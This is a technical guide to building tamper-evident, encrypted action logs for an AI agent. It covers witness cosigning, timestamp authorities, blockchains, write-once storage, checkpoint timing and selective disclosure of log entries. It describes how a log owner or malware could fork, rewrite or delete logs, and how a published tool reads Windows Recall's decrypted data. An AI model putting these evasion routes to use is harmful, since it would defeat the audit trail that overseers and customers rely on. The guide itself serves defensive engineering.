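| 10 | 7 | 3 |

Four is the smallest number that leaves any room for failure. For the office agent, three out of four would be a sensible rule.

The arithmetic holds only if the witnesses are independent, and under existing policies they aren't always. Sigsum's first production policy uses witnesses from three companies that share a parent company, a weakness that Rudberg (2026) points out in *Named policies for Sigsum*. Valsorda's directory has a two-of-three rule, and one of the three witnesses belongs to Geomys, which also runs the directory. If Geomys were dishonest, it could play the part of witness C.

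Some tools let the owner run all the witnesses. *Split-Trust* describes such a setup for a tool called nucleus, with witnesses in several regions and no outside parties. An intruder who takes over one machine can't roll back the log, but the owner can, because the owner controls the whole quorum.

The readers' quorums also have to overlap. If the customer and the auditor rely on entirely different sets of witnesses, the owner can show each set a different version of the log. In Valsorda's example, the rule requires cosignatures from three of ten witnesses, so people who monitor that log need cosignatures from at least eight. Because three and eight add up to more than ten, at least one witness must have signed both versions.

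### Agree on the log and the witnesses beforehand

Before a dispute, the customer or auditor needs to know the log's origin and public key, the witnesses' public keys, and the quorum. Sigsum calls this a policy. If the firm supplies the policy only after a complaint, it can name fake witnesses that it has just set up itself. The policy could be part of the contract with the customer, or the auditor could keep it.

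Even honest parties can have trouble distributing policies. Rudberg describes software projects that asked users to paste a policy into a file, which risked someone using the wrong one. Sigsum therefore began to ship policies with fixed names. The project shouldn't change a named policy after releasing it, so that a proof that passed under that name continues to pass.

The origin matters because witnesses track each log by that name. An owner who wants to hide a log's history can create a new origin, such as "firm.example/office-agent-2", get it onto the witnesses' lists and submit a rewritten log. The witnesses will sign it because they treat it as a new log. A customer will reject the rewritten log if they know the original name and key, but not if they only asked for "a witnessed log".

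The owner could also start two logs on the first day and decide later which one to show, and the timestamps on both would look equally good. Mih (2026) concedes in *The Checkpointed Local Log (CLL)*, a proposed internet standard, that witnessing a log can't prove it is the producer's only one. The draft leaves it to other arrangements to tie a log to an accountable party. A contract can do this by naming one log for each agent.

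A firm may have an honest reason to start a new log, such as a broken disk that held the only copy of the old one. It should then put the old log's last cosigned checkpoint into the first entry of the new log and tell the auditor. The auditor can't recover the lost entries but can tell from the checkpoint how many there were. A new key alone is no reason to start a new log, and in Mih's draft the log keeps its identity when the key changes. If a firm switches to a new log right after a complaint and can't produce the old one, the auditor should treat the gap as missing evidence.

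### From a proposal in 2015 to a network of witnesses

Syta and others proposed witness cosigning in 2015. In their design, an authority that issues important statements, such as certificates or timestamps, has a large group of witnesses check and sign each one, so anyone who steals the authority's key can't use it in secret. Sigsum adopted a variant for its logs that lets readers decide which witnesses to trust, whereas the original proposal gave the authority a central role in that choice.

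In Sigsum's early design, witnesses fetched new checkpoints from the log, and getting one cosigned could take five to ten minutes. With the C2SP protocol, the log contacts the witnesses and receives their answers directly, which Valsorda reports takes less than a second. But this also lets a dishonest log operator choose which version to send each witness. In 2022, Möller had instead suggested that a log should have to commit to a version before it can identify the requesting witness.

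Google's TrustFabric team developed OmniWitness, which several volunteers ran, and then ArmoredWitness, a small device with open hardware and software. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)* reports that custodians around the world keep 15 of these devices. The post counts them as a single "reputational unit" because one team is responsible for them all, so a log reader who requires confirmation from eight of the 15 is still trusting Google.

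The Witness Network maintains shared lists of logs, which participating witnesses load automatically. Most of the witnesses are still at the trial stage. IPng Networks' *Certificate Transparency* lists one witness for testing and one for staging, the last step before production. In late November 2026, its production witness was still under construction and had no launch date. Google also has a testing witness and a staging witness, and is preparing one for production. Geomys runs a staging witness with no one on call for failures. Including the three production witnesses in Sigsum's policy, there are at least eight witnesses, plus the ArmoredWitness devices.

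These witnesses can accept small logs. Valsorda proposed adding three lines to the testing list to register the key directory: the log's key, a limit of 1,440 requests a day and a contact address. A handful of witnesses then began to accept its checkpoints. The office agent would need only 20 requests a day per witness. IPng has tested its staging witness with 50,000 logs. The log's entries can stay private because the protocol never transmits them, but the log's name and key appear on a public list.

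A testing list is a weak basis for evidence in a commercial dispute, because Google warns that it may reset or withdraw its development witness without notice. The firm could ask its auditor, its insurer and two other outside parties to run witnesses, using open-source software such as OmniWitness. One witness can serve many logs, so an accounting firm could offer the service to all its clients. Google also invites inquiries about witnessing with a service guarantee.

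### Register entries or only checkpoints

In March 2026 the IETF published a broader standard, called SCITT, for registering signed statements about software and other products. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) describes a transparency service that checks each statement against its rules, adds it to its own log and returns a signed receipt. The issuer can encrypt the statement before submitting it. Anyone with the service's public key can check the receipt offline.

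An office agent could register each action this way. The firm would then have an outside record of entry 1,437, but it would have to send all 2,000 entries to a service every day. The service could also show different logs to different readers. The architecture allows several safeguards against this, including trusted hardware and agreement among several computers.

In Mih's draft from August 2026, the log stays on the producer's computer, and only checkpoints go to witnesses or to a SCITT service. Producers who publish checkpoints must declare the longest interval between them, so that others can notice if one is missing. They must also name their witnesses, and a witness run by the producer doesn't count. Entries after the last witnessed checkpoint have no more protection than those in a log without witnesses.

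An auditor has to check whether the service that issued a receipt compared the checkpoint with the previous one, because an ordinary SCITT service can register a checkpoint without doing so. Its receipt then proves only that the checkpoint existed at a certain time, and an owner could get valid receipts for both versions of a forked log. Only a service that checks that each checkpoint continues from the previous one acts as a witness in the C2SP sense.

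The draft is stricter than C2SP about mismatches. Each checkpoint must directly follow the last one the witness accepted, and the witness must treat any failure as evidence of tampering. If a laptop was offline at 14:36, it must therefore deliver its 14:36 checkpoint before the one from 15:00. Under C2SP, the laptop can skip the missed checkpoint and prove that the log has only grown since the last one that arrived.

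The two systems aren't interchangeable. Mih uses a Merkle Mountain Range, which keeps a row of complete trees instead of joining everything under one root. A log of 2,000 entries would have six trees, with 1,024, 512, 256, 128, 64 and 16 entries. Mih's checkpoints use a binary format, and a C2SP witness can't verify that format or the proofs. The draft is a first version by a single author and expires in March 2027, so C2SP gives an engineer who wants to start now more to build on.

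### What a witness cannot confirm

Like a signing chip, a witness cannot check whether an entry is true. If the entries are false, Mih writes, the result is "a perfectly witnessed set of false records".

A witness also cannot detect an action that was never logged. The abstract of Mih's draft promises "completeness", but the body limits this to the entries that the producer put into the log.

Other people can read the entries in public logs and report problems they find. Valsorda considers such logs useless without this monitoring. Nobody outside the firm reads a private action log by default, so the firm has to give the auditor access to the entries. The witnesses then ensure that the auditor and the customer see the same history.

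The owner may delete the whole log or claim that the disk failed, and a witness that holds only a root can't reconstruct the email from it. The cosigned checkpoint still proves that a log of 2,000 entries existed, which makes the loss harder to deny. To preserve the contents, someone else needs a copy, and C2SP has a separate role for this, called a mirror. According to *tlog mirror*, the log uploads its entries to the mirror, which adds its own signature later and under a different name from any witness that the same operator runs. A reader can therefore require a mirror's signature in addition to the quorum. For a private log, the firm would have to trust the mirror with its emails or encrypt the entries before uploading them.

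## Choose where to keep timestamps and copies, and how often to send them

A witness keeps only a hash, so it can reveal that a log was changed but can't restore a deleted one. Restoring it requires a copy of the entries on another machine. An engineer therefore has to decide separately who receives the hashes and who, if anyone, receives the entries. The engineer also has to choose how often to send them, because the interval between deliveries determines the exposure window.

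### Sending a hash and sending the entries

Sending hashes uses almost no bandwidth. Twenty checkpoints a day contain 640 bytes of hashes, plus signatures. A copy of the entries takes up about a megabyte a day if each entry is 512 bytes, the size Bindschaedler and colleagues measured, and far more if the entries include attachments or the contents of files. As with a mirror, the firm has to encrypt the copy or trust whoever stores it.

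With AgentSystems Notary, a tool described in LangChain's documentation, prompts and responses stay in the owner's storage. The tool sends a hash of each interaction, with details such as the session's identifier, either to Arweave, a public network for permanent storage, or to a service that AgentSystems runs. In a dispute, the owner hands over the original files and the auditor recomputes the hashes. LangChain's claim that this removes the need to trust the owner holds only for changes made after hashing. An owner can still keep an interaction from the tool, or delete a file later and leave the auditor with only its hash.

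The recipients differ in what they keep and in how much power they leave to the owner:

| Recipient | What it keeps | Whom the auditor must trust | Evidence of time | What the owner can still do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timestamp authority, which signs hashes with the current time | Usually nothing the auditor can use | The authority | Signed time | Discard the signed time, or get one for each of two versions |
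| Public blockchain, a record that many computers maintain jointly | The hash | The network as a whole | Time of the block | Delete the entries, or publish a second log under another identity |
| Write-once cloud storage | The entries | The cloud provider | Time of upload | Close the account, if it is the owner's |
| Company log server | The entries | The company's administrators | Time of arrival | Change or delete anything |
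| Write-protected local device | The entries | The device's maker and whoever can authorise deletion | The computer's own clock | Destroy the device |

With all five, the owner can also withhold an entry by never sending it.

### What a timestamp authority proves

Adams, Cain and colleagues (2001), in *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)*, define the standard way to request a timestamp, often called RFC 3161. For the 15:00 checkpoint, it works as follows:

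1. The logging service hashes the signed checkpoint and sends the hash to the authority with a random number.
2. The authority checks that the hash has the right length. It doesn't see the checkpoint itself.
3. The authority returns a signed token that contains the hash, the time, a serial number and the random number.
4. The logging service checks all of these, stores the token and sends a copy to the auditor.

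The token doesn't identify the requester, so a token for a bare hash doesn't show whose log it belongs to. The firm should therefore timestamp a checkpoint that already contains the log's name and signature.

The token proves that the checkpoint existed by 15:00, but not that the email left at 14:44:53 or that the harness wrote the entry then.

The firm can also establish an earliest time for an entry. Suppose the harness copies the 14:36 token into entry 1,401. Nobody could have known that token's signature before 14:36, so nobody could have computed the chain's later hashes before then. Together with the 15:00 token, this shows that someone added entry 1,437 to the chain between 14:36 and 15:00, though the entry may still be false.

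A token can include the accuracy of its time. If two tokens are each accurate to one second, an auditor can be sure of their order only if their times are more than two seconds apart. This is precise enough for an agent that acts every 14.4 seconds.

The main risk is the authority's signing key. Anyone who steals it can issue backdated tokens, and Adams and colleagues conclude that nobody can then trust any token signed with that key. They suggest that the authority keep a record of every token it issues, or that users get tokens from two authorities. A firm that keeps logs for many years also needs to get its old tokens timestamped again, because keys expire and signature methods weaken.

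A timestamp authority will give an owner valid tokens for both versions of a forked log, as will a SCITT service that doesn't compare checkpoints. The auditor can guard against this by requiring the firm to send each token as soon as it arrives and accepting only one per checkpoint.

### What a blockchain costs and what it adds

Bindschaedler and colleagues divide log entries into groups and publish one hash per group on a blockchain. A small program on the blockchain, called a contract, stores each hash with the sender's address and the time of the block.

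Ethereum, a large public blockchain, charges for computation in units called gas. In 100 transactions on a test network, the recorder used an average of 91,800 gas per hash. To estimate the price, the researchers assumed 30 gwei per unit of gas, where a gwei is a billionth of an ether, and $2,500 per ether:

91,800 × 30 × 10⁻⁹ × $2,500 = $6.885 per hash

A log of 100,000 events in groups of 100 needs 1,000 hashes, which would cost $6,885 on Ethereum. The total would be $2.30 on a secondary network, which processes transactions more cheaply and settles them on Ethereum, at an assumed price of 0.01 gwei per unit of gas. The 3,000-fold difference comes entirely from the two assumed gas prices, and the paper describes its dollar figures as illustrative. The formula also leaves out the fee that secondary networks commonly charge for publishing data on Ethereum. At the paper's prices, the office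 agent's 20 checkpoints would cost about $138 a day on Ethereum or 5 cents on the secondary network.

Parties who use a blockchain still have to arrange some things beforehand. The customer has to know which contract and which sender's address belong to the firm, and the firm has to publish these somewhere else, for example in a signed statement. Otherwise the firm could keep two logs under two addresses, just as it could with witnesses. The parties also have to arrange storage for the entries and proofs, because the blockchain holds neither. For these reasons, some of which the paper itself gives, it goes too far in arguing that a blockchain is the only option it compares that suits parties who haven't agreed on an intermediary in advance.

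As with Ethereum, a customer can accept a timestamp authority after a dispute has begun. EU law presumes that a timestamp from a qualified provider shows the correct time, even if the parties did not choose that provider together.

The experiments don't support the stronger claim either. Bindschaedler and colleagues didn't test a timestamp authority, and the configurations that failed their test of neutral verification could not have passed because they had sent nothing to any outside party. The researchers accept that a timestamp authority or a transparency log may be simpler and cheaper for parties who have already agreed on an auditor. Brömme (2026), in *A Black Box for Agentic Processes*, also proposes blockchain records for agents, but says that either alternative could fill the same role if users state whom they are trusting.

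With a blockchain, no single company holds a key that can backdate a hash, and the record remains if the firm or an authority closes. If the firm publishes two different hashes for the same group of entries under one address, anyone can see both. The paper treats the earlier one as valid and the later one as evidence of misconduct. However, on many secondary networks a single operator orders the transactions and could delay a checkpoint. Users can usually bypass that operator by submitting the checkpoint through Ethereum.

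For the office agent, timestamp tokens from two authorities and cosignatures from independent witnesses would give most of this protection without making the log's cost depend on the price of ether. A blockchain makes more sense if the parties are in different countries and neither would accept an institution from the other's country.

### Copies in the cloud or on a company server

Write-once storage lets a user add a file but not change or delete it before a set date. AWS's *Locking objects with Object Lock* describes two modes for Amazon's cloud storage. In compliance mode, no user can delete a protected file early, not even the one with full control of the account, except by deleting the whole account. In governance mode, users with a special permission can remove the protection. Amazon's web console includes the override in its requests by default, so an administrator with that permission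 can delete a protected log as easily as an ordinary file. A firm that wants others to trust the copy as evidence, even against the firm itself, should use compliance mode, preferably in an account that belongs to the auditor.

The lock protects a particular version of a file. Malware with the firm's upload password could still upload a false log under the same name, or add a marker that makes the file appear deleted. The original version remains, so the auditor has to list all versions instead of downloading the newest. Once the retention period ends, users can delete the file normally, so the period should be longer than the time a customer has to bring a claim.

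Many companies already collect logs on a central server. Microsoft's *Use Windows Event Forwarding to help with intrusion detection* explains how Windows computers can send selected event log records to such a server. On a company network, Windows encrypts this connection by default, and each side verifies the other's identity. A harness that writes its entries to the Windows event log could use the same channel.

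The delivery setting greatly affects how long events wait before being sent. The "normal" option sends events in groups of five, or after 15 minutes if fewer have accumulated. If the office agent's entries were the only events, entries 1,436 to 1,440 would be sent together at 14:45:36, about 43 seconds after the email. Another option holds events for up to 30 seconds, and one intended for slow connections holds them for up to six hours. An administrator can also set the computer to send each event individually.

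A company server is a good defence against malware on a laptop and against an employee who wants to hide an email. It gives a customer little protection against the company, whose administrators control the server. The company can fix this by having the server send its own checkpoints to outside witnesses.

The auditor should collect the hashes and copies directly from wherever they are stored. TYPO3 gives this advice for its password vault and warns that a file of saved hashes is only as trustworthy as the place that stores it. The vault's verification program also looks for the highest entry number in that file instead of reading the last line, so an attacker can't make a shortened log look complete by appending an older hash.

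### HardLog and protected local storage

Ordinary write-once drives don't need a network, but someone has to replace them when they are full. *HARDLOG* (Ahmad, Lee and Peinado, 2022) describes a reusable alternative. The $120 device combines a small computer board with a solid-state drive and connects to a Linux computer by USB. It adds incoming records to the end of its log and rejects changes to old ones. Only an administrator with the right key can delete records, through an encrypted connection that the monitored computer relays but can't read.

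HardLog records system calls, the requests that programs make to the operating system. A busy computer can produce hundreds of thousands of records a second, too many for it to wait for each one to be stored. HardLog therefore makes the computer wait only before 11 kinds of critical call, such as those that start a program or change permissions, until the device confirms that it holds all records so far. For 33 other kinds, the computer carries on and sends the records within 15 milliseconds when using a one-megabyte buffer. With a ten-megabyte buffer, the longest delay was 83 milliseconds. Across programs such as Firefox and SQLite, HardLog slowed the computer by an average of 6.3%.

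Later researchers found 15 milliseconds too long. In *Rethinking System Audit Architectures for High Event Coverage and Synchronous Log Availability*, Gandhi, Banerjee and colleagues (2023) ran a simple attack that tampered with memory in about 5 milliseconds. Their system, OmniLog, records every system call. Before each call proceeds, OmniLog copies its record into memory that the operating system can't reach, then writes it to a protected drive. It slowed real programs by only 3.2% to 3.6%. They also examined 164 published attacks on the Linux kernel and found that even the best of the common recording rules captured only 15.4% of an attack's system calls on average.

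*The HitchHiker’s Guide to High-Assurance System Observability Protection with Efficient Permission Switches* (2024) criticizes many such designs for relying on large isolation software, which can itself have flaws. Its system protects small batches of logs in memory, with reported delays 93.3% to 99.3% shorter than those of the best earlier system. Zhao and colleagues (2025) consider special hardware impractical for ordinary computers and cloud servers, so their logger, Nitro, detects changes to logs instead of preventing them.

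An ordinary drive is fast enough for an action log. Ahmad and colleagues measured about 90 microseconds to send a 512-byte block to a drive over USB 3.0. At that speed, if the office agent waited for each of its 2,000 daily entries to be sent, it would lose less than a fifth of a second a day.

HardLog assumes that nobody attacks the device physically and that its administrator is honest. The log owner may violate both assumptions. If the auditor, rather than the owner, holds the deletion key, the owner can still unplug or destroy the device but can't quietly edit its records.

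### How often to send a checkpoint

At one checkpoint per 100 actions, the office agent sends 20 a day, one every 24 minutes on average. The exposure window grows from zero to 24 minutes and then starts again, so a typical entry waits 12 minutes. With one checkpoint a minute, only about four actions are exposed at any time. The table uses the Flight Recorder's assumed prices:

| Rule | Checkpoints a day | Entries exposed at most | Wait for entry 1,437 | Ethereum, per day | Secondary network, per day |
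|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every 100 actions | 20 | 100 | 15 min 7 s | $138 | $0.05 |
| Every 10 minutes | 48 | About 42 | 5 min 7 s | $330 | $0.11 |
| Every minute | 480 | About 4 | 7 s | $3,305 | $1.10 |
| Every action | 2,000 | 1 | Delivery time only | $13,770 | $4.59 |

The right interval depends on how quickly the forger can act. If the owner learns about the wrong recipient from a complaint a week later, sending even one hash a day is enough to reveal a change. Malware can act faster. If it takes over the laptop at 14:45:10, it can still change the email's entry undetected under the first two rules. Under the one-minute rule, the 14:45 checkpoint already protects that entry, but not the next one, from 14:45:07.

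Agents rarely work at a steady pace. A coding agent that makes 80 tool calls in a minute would leave up to 80 entries exposed under the one-minute rule. It is better to combine two limits, such as one minute or ten entries, whichever comes first.

### Send a checkpoint before a consequential action

Even a short interval between checkpoints leaves the record of the most important action unprotected for a time. HardLog prevents this for critical system calls by protecting the record before the call runs, and a harness can do the same for emails, payments and deletions. The harness should already record and sign each proposed call before running the tool. For these actions, it should also include the recipient's address and the hash of any attachment in the entry, send a checkpoint covering the entry to the witnesses or the timestamp authority, and act only after verifying the receipt.

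With this rule, the evidence about entry 1,437 exists before the email is sent. Malware that arrives afterwards is too late to falsify it, and the owner would have to falsify the address before anyone knew it was wrong. If the computer crashes between the receipt and the result, the log shows a proposed email with no outcome. The auditor should then treat the email as possibly sent and ask the mail provider.

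Brömme similarly recommends handling routine messages in periodic batches, and external tool calls, privilege changes, human approvals, policy exceptions and data transfers immediately. A blockchain is a poor choice for immediate receipts because a transaction can take minutes to become final, but the firm can still use one to publish a daily hash. A witness or timestamp authority can usually return a receipt in about a second, which adds about a minute of waiting each day if the agent sends 60 emails.

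For consequential actions, the harness should also send the entry itself to a separate store, because the receipt alone doesn't preserve the email's text.

### When the laptop is offline

Suppose a laptop is offline on a train from 10:00 to 12:00, and the agent keeps working on local files and adds 500 log entries. The laptop can't get receipts during that time, so no outside party can vouch for any of the entries before noon.

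The harness can queue its entries and protect them with keys that it replaces and erases. *PillarBox* protects security alerts this way while they wait on a computer that an attacker has compromised. It can also conceal the alerts so that the attacker can't read them. In the example, the erased keys protect the earlier entries from malware that arrives at 11:30, but not from an owner who copied the first key.

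The queue also needs enough space. Windows Event Forwarding uses the local event log as its queue and sends the backlog when the connection returns. According to Microsoft, the server receives no notice if the log fills up and Windows overwrites old events. A hash chain would reveal the gap but not restore the entries. When its storage is full, HardLog blocks programs that would create new records, and a harness could pause the agent in the same way.

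The actions an agent may take offline should depend on their risk. The agent can keep reading files and drafting text, but it should wait for a receipt before deleting files, changing access rights or approving payments. It should also wait before placing an email in the outbox, because the mail program may send the email as soon as the connection returns, before the harness has delivered its checkpoint.

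Some tools never block an action for this reason. TYPO3's vault, for example, keeps working when it can't deliver its records, and reports the failure. According to TYPO3, a failed delivery isn't evidence of tampering, but entries written during the outage have no independent copy. Continuing to work is reasonable for a password vault that staff need in an emergency, but harder to justify for an agent that can email a contract to a stranger.

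An outage may also be deliberate. Bindschaedler and colleagues warn that an operator can delay publishing hashes, and a checkpoint can't show whether the laptop lost its connection in a tunnel or someone turned off the Wi-Fi. To make gaps noticeable, the firm can promise to send a checkpoint every minute while the agent runs, even when there are no new entries, and a signed closing message when it stops. Windows Event Forwarding sends similar signals when a computer has no events to forward. Somebody outside the firm has to check that these messages arrive.

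| What the auditor sees | How to read it |
|---|---|
| A closing message at 17:00, then nothing until morning | Normal end of the day |
| Silence from 10:00 to 12:00, then a checkpoint that extends the last one | A lost connection or a deliberate delay; outside protection for these entries starts at 12:00 |
| No checkpoints from 14:40 to 15:10, but the mail server received an email at 14:44:53 | The laptop had a connection, so the firm must explain why the checkpoints failed |
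| A checkpoint after the silence that doesn't extend the last one | Someone restored or rewrote the log, or the disk lost data |

In the third case, a firewall may have blocked the witnesses but not the mail server. The firm should be able to show this from the firewall's settings or from failures on other computers that day.

The contract should also limit how long the agent may run without a receipt, for example to four hours. An agent working at the office agent's pace would still log 1,000 entries in that time, which the owner could rewrite before sending a checkpoint. A firm whose agents rarely leave the office can accept a much shorter limit.

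## Encrypt the stored log and keep it checkable

An action log can contain emails, file contents and passwords, so every copy is worth stealing. Encryption hides this material from people without the key, but it reveals only some kinds of tampering. An engineer can keep the details secret and the log checkable by putting a small readable record of each action in the hash chain and encrypting the details separately. An auditor can then verify the whole log but decrypt the details of only the entries that matter to a dispute. This requires the firm to keep the encryption keys secret and avoid losing them.

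### What full-disk encryption leaves open

FileVault on a Mac and BitLocker on Windows encrypt the whole disk, so a thief who takes the office laptop while it is switched off usually can't read the log. But once the user has logged in, the operating system decrypts each file for any program with permission to open it. Malware in the user's account can then read the log as easily as if the disk were not encrypted. Disk encryption also doesn't protect a backup copied to an unencrypted external drive.

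Disk encryption can have flaws too. Okemwa (2026) reports in *Windows 11’s June Patch Tuesday closes an intentional BitLocker backdoor* that a Windows update fixed a BitLocker flaw that gave access to files. An auditor who relies on disk encryption should ask when the laptop was last updated.

If the harness itself encrypts the log before writing it, people and programs without the key can't read the file, even from a backup or synchronised folder. On Windows and Linux, though, malware running in the user's account can usually get a key from the system's secret store.

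### How ChatGPT and Recall exposed stored history

In July 2024, the developer Pedro José Pereira Vieito found that OpenAI's ChatGPT app for the Mac stored conversations in plain text. According to MacRumors' *ChatGPT Mac App Stored User Chats in Plain Text* (2024), Pereira Vieito wrote a small program that displayed the conversations outside the app. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI's ChatGPT Mac App Stored Conversation History Outside the Sandbox* quotes Pereira Vieito's warning that any running program could read the chats without a permission prompt. The blogger had only signed in to the app, but it had already downloaded the blogger's entire ChatGPT history. Disk encryption would not have protected the chats, because the user was logged in.

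9to5Mac's *ChatGPT app for macOS raises privacy concerns* reports that OpenAI then released a version that encrypts the stored chats. That report describes the app in 2024, so an auditor should still check the files of the version in use.

Microsoft's Recall takes a screenshot of a Windows PC every few seconds and makes the history searchable. The BL:UF's *Microsoft Rebuilt Windows Recall After a Security Disaster* says the version Microsoft planned to launch in 2024 kept its database unencrypted, so any app could extract it. Microsoft restricted Recall to testers that June and redesigned it. According to Microsoft's *Update on Recall security and privacy architecture* (2024), the new version always encrypts screenshots. The computer's TPM protects the keys, which are tied to the user's Windows Hello sign-in. Only code in an isolated area of memory called an enclave can use them.

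The researcher Hagenah later got around this without breaking the encryption. iTnews' *Microsoft says new Windows Recall bypass isn't a vulnerability* explains that the program displaying the screenshots runs outside the enclave, and that another program in the same account can insert code into it. Hagenah, who called the enclave "rock solid", published a tool that can read the decrypted screenshots and text as they pass through that program. Microsoft doesn't consider the bypass a vulnerability.

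In September 2026, The BL:UF reported that fewer than 10% of Windows 11 PCs could run Recall. GeekWire's *Microsoft’s Windows Recall still raises security red flags* says that the University of Pennsylvania strongly urged its administrators to disable it. Microsoft is also testing an alternative called Context Vault, to which users add material by hand, according to TechRadar's *Windows 11 could get a very different take on Recall*. But *Windows 11* (2026), a German news report from November, says the company apparently still plans to offer Recall more widely after some changes.

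An encrypted action log has the same weakness as Recall, because someone eventually has to decrypt it to read it. If the user opens the log in an ordinary viewer, malware in the same account may be able to copy the decrypted text. The auditor should therefore decrypt disputed entries on a different computer.

### Encrypt the whole database or each entry

An engineer can encrypt each log entry separately or put the log into an encrypted database such as SQLCipher, an encrypted version of the widely used SQLite. SQLCipher encrypts the database file in fixed-size blocks called pages, and programs with the key can search it like any other database. AGNTCY's *Architecture* describes SHADI, an agent runtime that keeps agents' local memory in a SQLCipher database and the key in the operating system's secret store. SHADI releases the key only after verifying the session, but *Architecture* doesn't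 claim that this protects against a compromised operating system.

| Question | SQLCipher | Encryption of each entry |
|---|---|---|
| What can someone without the key see? | Little more than the file's size | The number of entries, their sizes and any fields left readable |
| How does the user search the log? | With ordinary database queries | By the readable fields, or by decrypting entries first |
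| How does an auditor get only three entries? | Someone with the key exports them | The firm hands over three keys |
| Can the firm make one entry unreadable by destroying a key? | No, one key opens everything | Yes, if that entry has its own key |

SQLCipher is easier for a user who wants to browse the agent's history privately. Encrypting each entry suits a log that may become evidence, because an auditor can check the original entries instead of trusting the firm's export. A harness can do both by storing separately encrypted entries in a SQLCipher database, so that a thief can't see how many entries there are or when they were made.

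### What authenticated encryption detects

Authenticated encryption hides a text and adds a tag that, much like a MAC, reveals changes. With AES-256-GCM, a common method, the program supplies a key, the text and a nonce, which is a value it must never use twice with the same key. It gets back the ciphertext and the tag. If someone changes even one bit of either, decryption fails.

*aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a gateway that decides which tool calls an agent may make and encrypts message contents, tool arguments and results with AES-256-GCM. The gateway runs on a separate computer and keeps one master key for all of this data.

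The tag can also cover unencrypted data, and an engineer should use this to tie each ciphertext to its log and entry number. Otherwise an attacker could swap the encrypted contents of entries 1,436 and 1,437, and both would still decrypt correctly.

But each tag covers only one entry. If someone deletes entry 1,437, the other 1,999 still decrypt. If someone restores the 14:36 version of the file, all its tags are still valid. Anyone with the key can also encrypt a false entry with the corrected address and give it a valid tag.

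| Adversary | With full-disk encryption only | With authenticated encryption of each entry |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental damage | May go unnoticed | Garbled entries fail to decrypt, but missing ones go unnoticed |
| Thief with the switched-off laptop or a backup | Can't read the laptop's disk, but can read an unencrypted backup | Can't read either, unless the key is there in readable form |
| Same-account attacker without the log's key | Can read and change everything | Can't read or alter an entry, but can delete entries or restore an old file |
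| Same-account attacker with the log's key | Can read and change everything | Can read everything and write false entries |
| Administrator-level attacker | Can read and change everything | Can take the key from memory and do the same |
| Log owner | Can read and change everything | Has the key and can do the same |

Encryption therefore has to work alongside the hash chain and the outside checkpoints.

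### Separate a small record from an encrypted payload

If the harness encrypted complete entries, including their numbers and hashes, nobody without the keys could check the chain. Bindschaedler and colleagues avoid this by dividing each entry into a record and a payload. In the example, the email's entry would look like this:

| Part | Contents for entry 1,437 | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Record | Entry number, event ID, time, "send email", the recorder's identity, the hash of the previous record and the hash of the payload | Anyone with the log |
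| Payload | Recipient, subject, text, attached contract and the mail server's reply | Anyone with the key to this entry |

The hash chain and the Merkle tree cover only the records. An auditor can therefore check that all 2,000 entries are present and in order, up to the last checkpoint, without reading any emails. If the auditor later receives the payload of entry 1,437, its hash has to match the one in the record.

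An engineer should check that encryption is switched on. Bindschaedler and colleagues list "payloads encrypted by default" among their goals, but they describe a prototype that encrypts payloads only when the operator enables selective disclosure. They don't list encryption in any of the five configurations in their speed test, so the delays they measured probably don't include encryption time.

The harness should save the encrypted payload before adding the record to the chain. If the computer crashes between the two steps, the log is left with an unused payload instead of a record whose contents are missing.

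The readable records still show when the agent worked and which tools it used. If a tool's name is sensitive, as with a tool for filing complaints about colleagues, the engineer can move the name into the payload. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposal for logging joint work by people and agents, recommends using references, hashes and encrypted stores instead of putting sensitive material directly into permanent entries. It also states that its protocol doesn't fully solve confidentiality.

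### Give an auditor the keys to three entries

To disclose one payload without the rest, every entry needs its own key. Bindschaedler and colleagues derive all the keys from one master secret:

K_t = HKDF(master, epoch_t)

k_{t,i} = HKDF(K_t, event_i)

HKDF is a standard function for deriving keys from a secret. An epoch is a group of entries identified by epoch_t, and each entry is identified by event_i. K_t is the epoch's key, and k_{t,i} encrypts one entry's payload. Anyone with K_t can compute the epoch's payload keys, but someone with only payload keys cannot compute K_t.

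With groups of 100, the email belongs to group 15, which covers entries 1,401 to 1,500. Suppose the auditor wants to read three entries from that group: the address lookup in entry 1,430, the email in entry 1,437 and a reply from the wrong recipient in entry 1,460. The disclosure works as follows:

1. The firm gives the auditor the three encrypted payloads and the keys k₁₅,₁₄₃₀, k₁₅,₁₄₃₇ and k₁₅,₁₄₆₀.
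2. The auditor decrypts the payloads.
3. The auditor hashes each payload and compares the result with the hash in its record.
4. The auditor checks the three records against a checkpoint that the witnesses signed.

The three keys cannot open the other 1,997 entries. If the firm hands over K₁₅ instead, the auditor can open all 100 entries in the group, because the readable records contain the event IDs needed to compute each entry's key. With the master secret, the auditor could open the whole log.

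Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that a subpoena could force a firm to hand over K_t, so the scheme limits disclosure only if the auditor accepts individual keys. With smaller groups, each group key reveals less. But even if the keys were random and unrelated, a court could still order the firm to hand over all of them.

The group keys can also limit what malware can decrypt. If the master secret stays on a company server and the laptop receives only the key for the current group, malware that copies K₁₅ can't compute K₁₄ or K₁₆. If the laptop will be offline, the server can send it a few group keys in advance.

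The auditor, not the firm, should choose which entries to open. The auditor can use the readable records to request, for example, every email between 14:00 and 15:30. If the firm chooses, it can leave out an embarrassing entry. *PCM* (Ghosh, 2026) describes a protocol that lets agents support claims to each other with log entries. The sender decides which entries to show, so, as Ghosh acknowledges, the protocol can't prove that something didn't happen. For routine checks, the auditor can open a random sample. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) uses a public source of random numbers to select which items someone must reveal.

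### Add a secret random value to each hash

The payload's hash can reveal the payload even if nobody has its key. Suppose entry 1,436 is a customer lookup whose payload is just a four-digit customer number. Anyone with the record can hash all 10,000 possible numbers and compare each result with the hash in the record. At a million hashes a second, this takes at most a hundredth of a second.

Longer payloads can have the same problem. Someone who already has the email's text and the contract, and knows the format of the payload, may have only the recipient left to guess. If the firm has 10,000 customers, that person needs at most 10,000 guesses to find out who received the email. An unpredictable value in the payload, such as a message number from the mail server, would make guessing harder, but not every payload has one.

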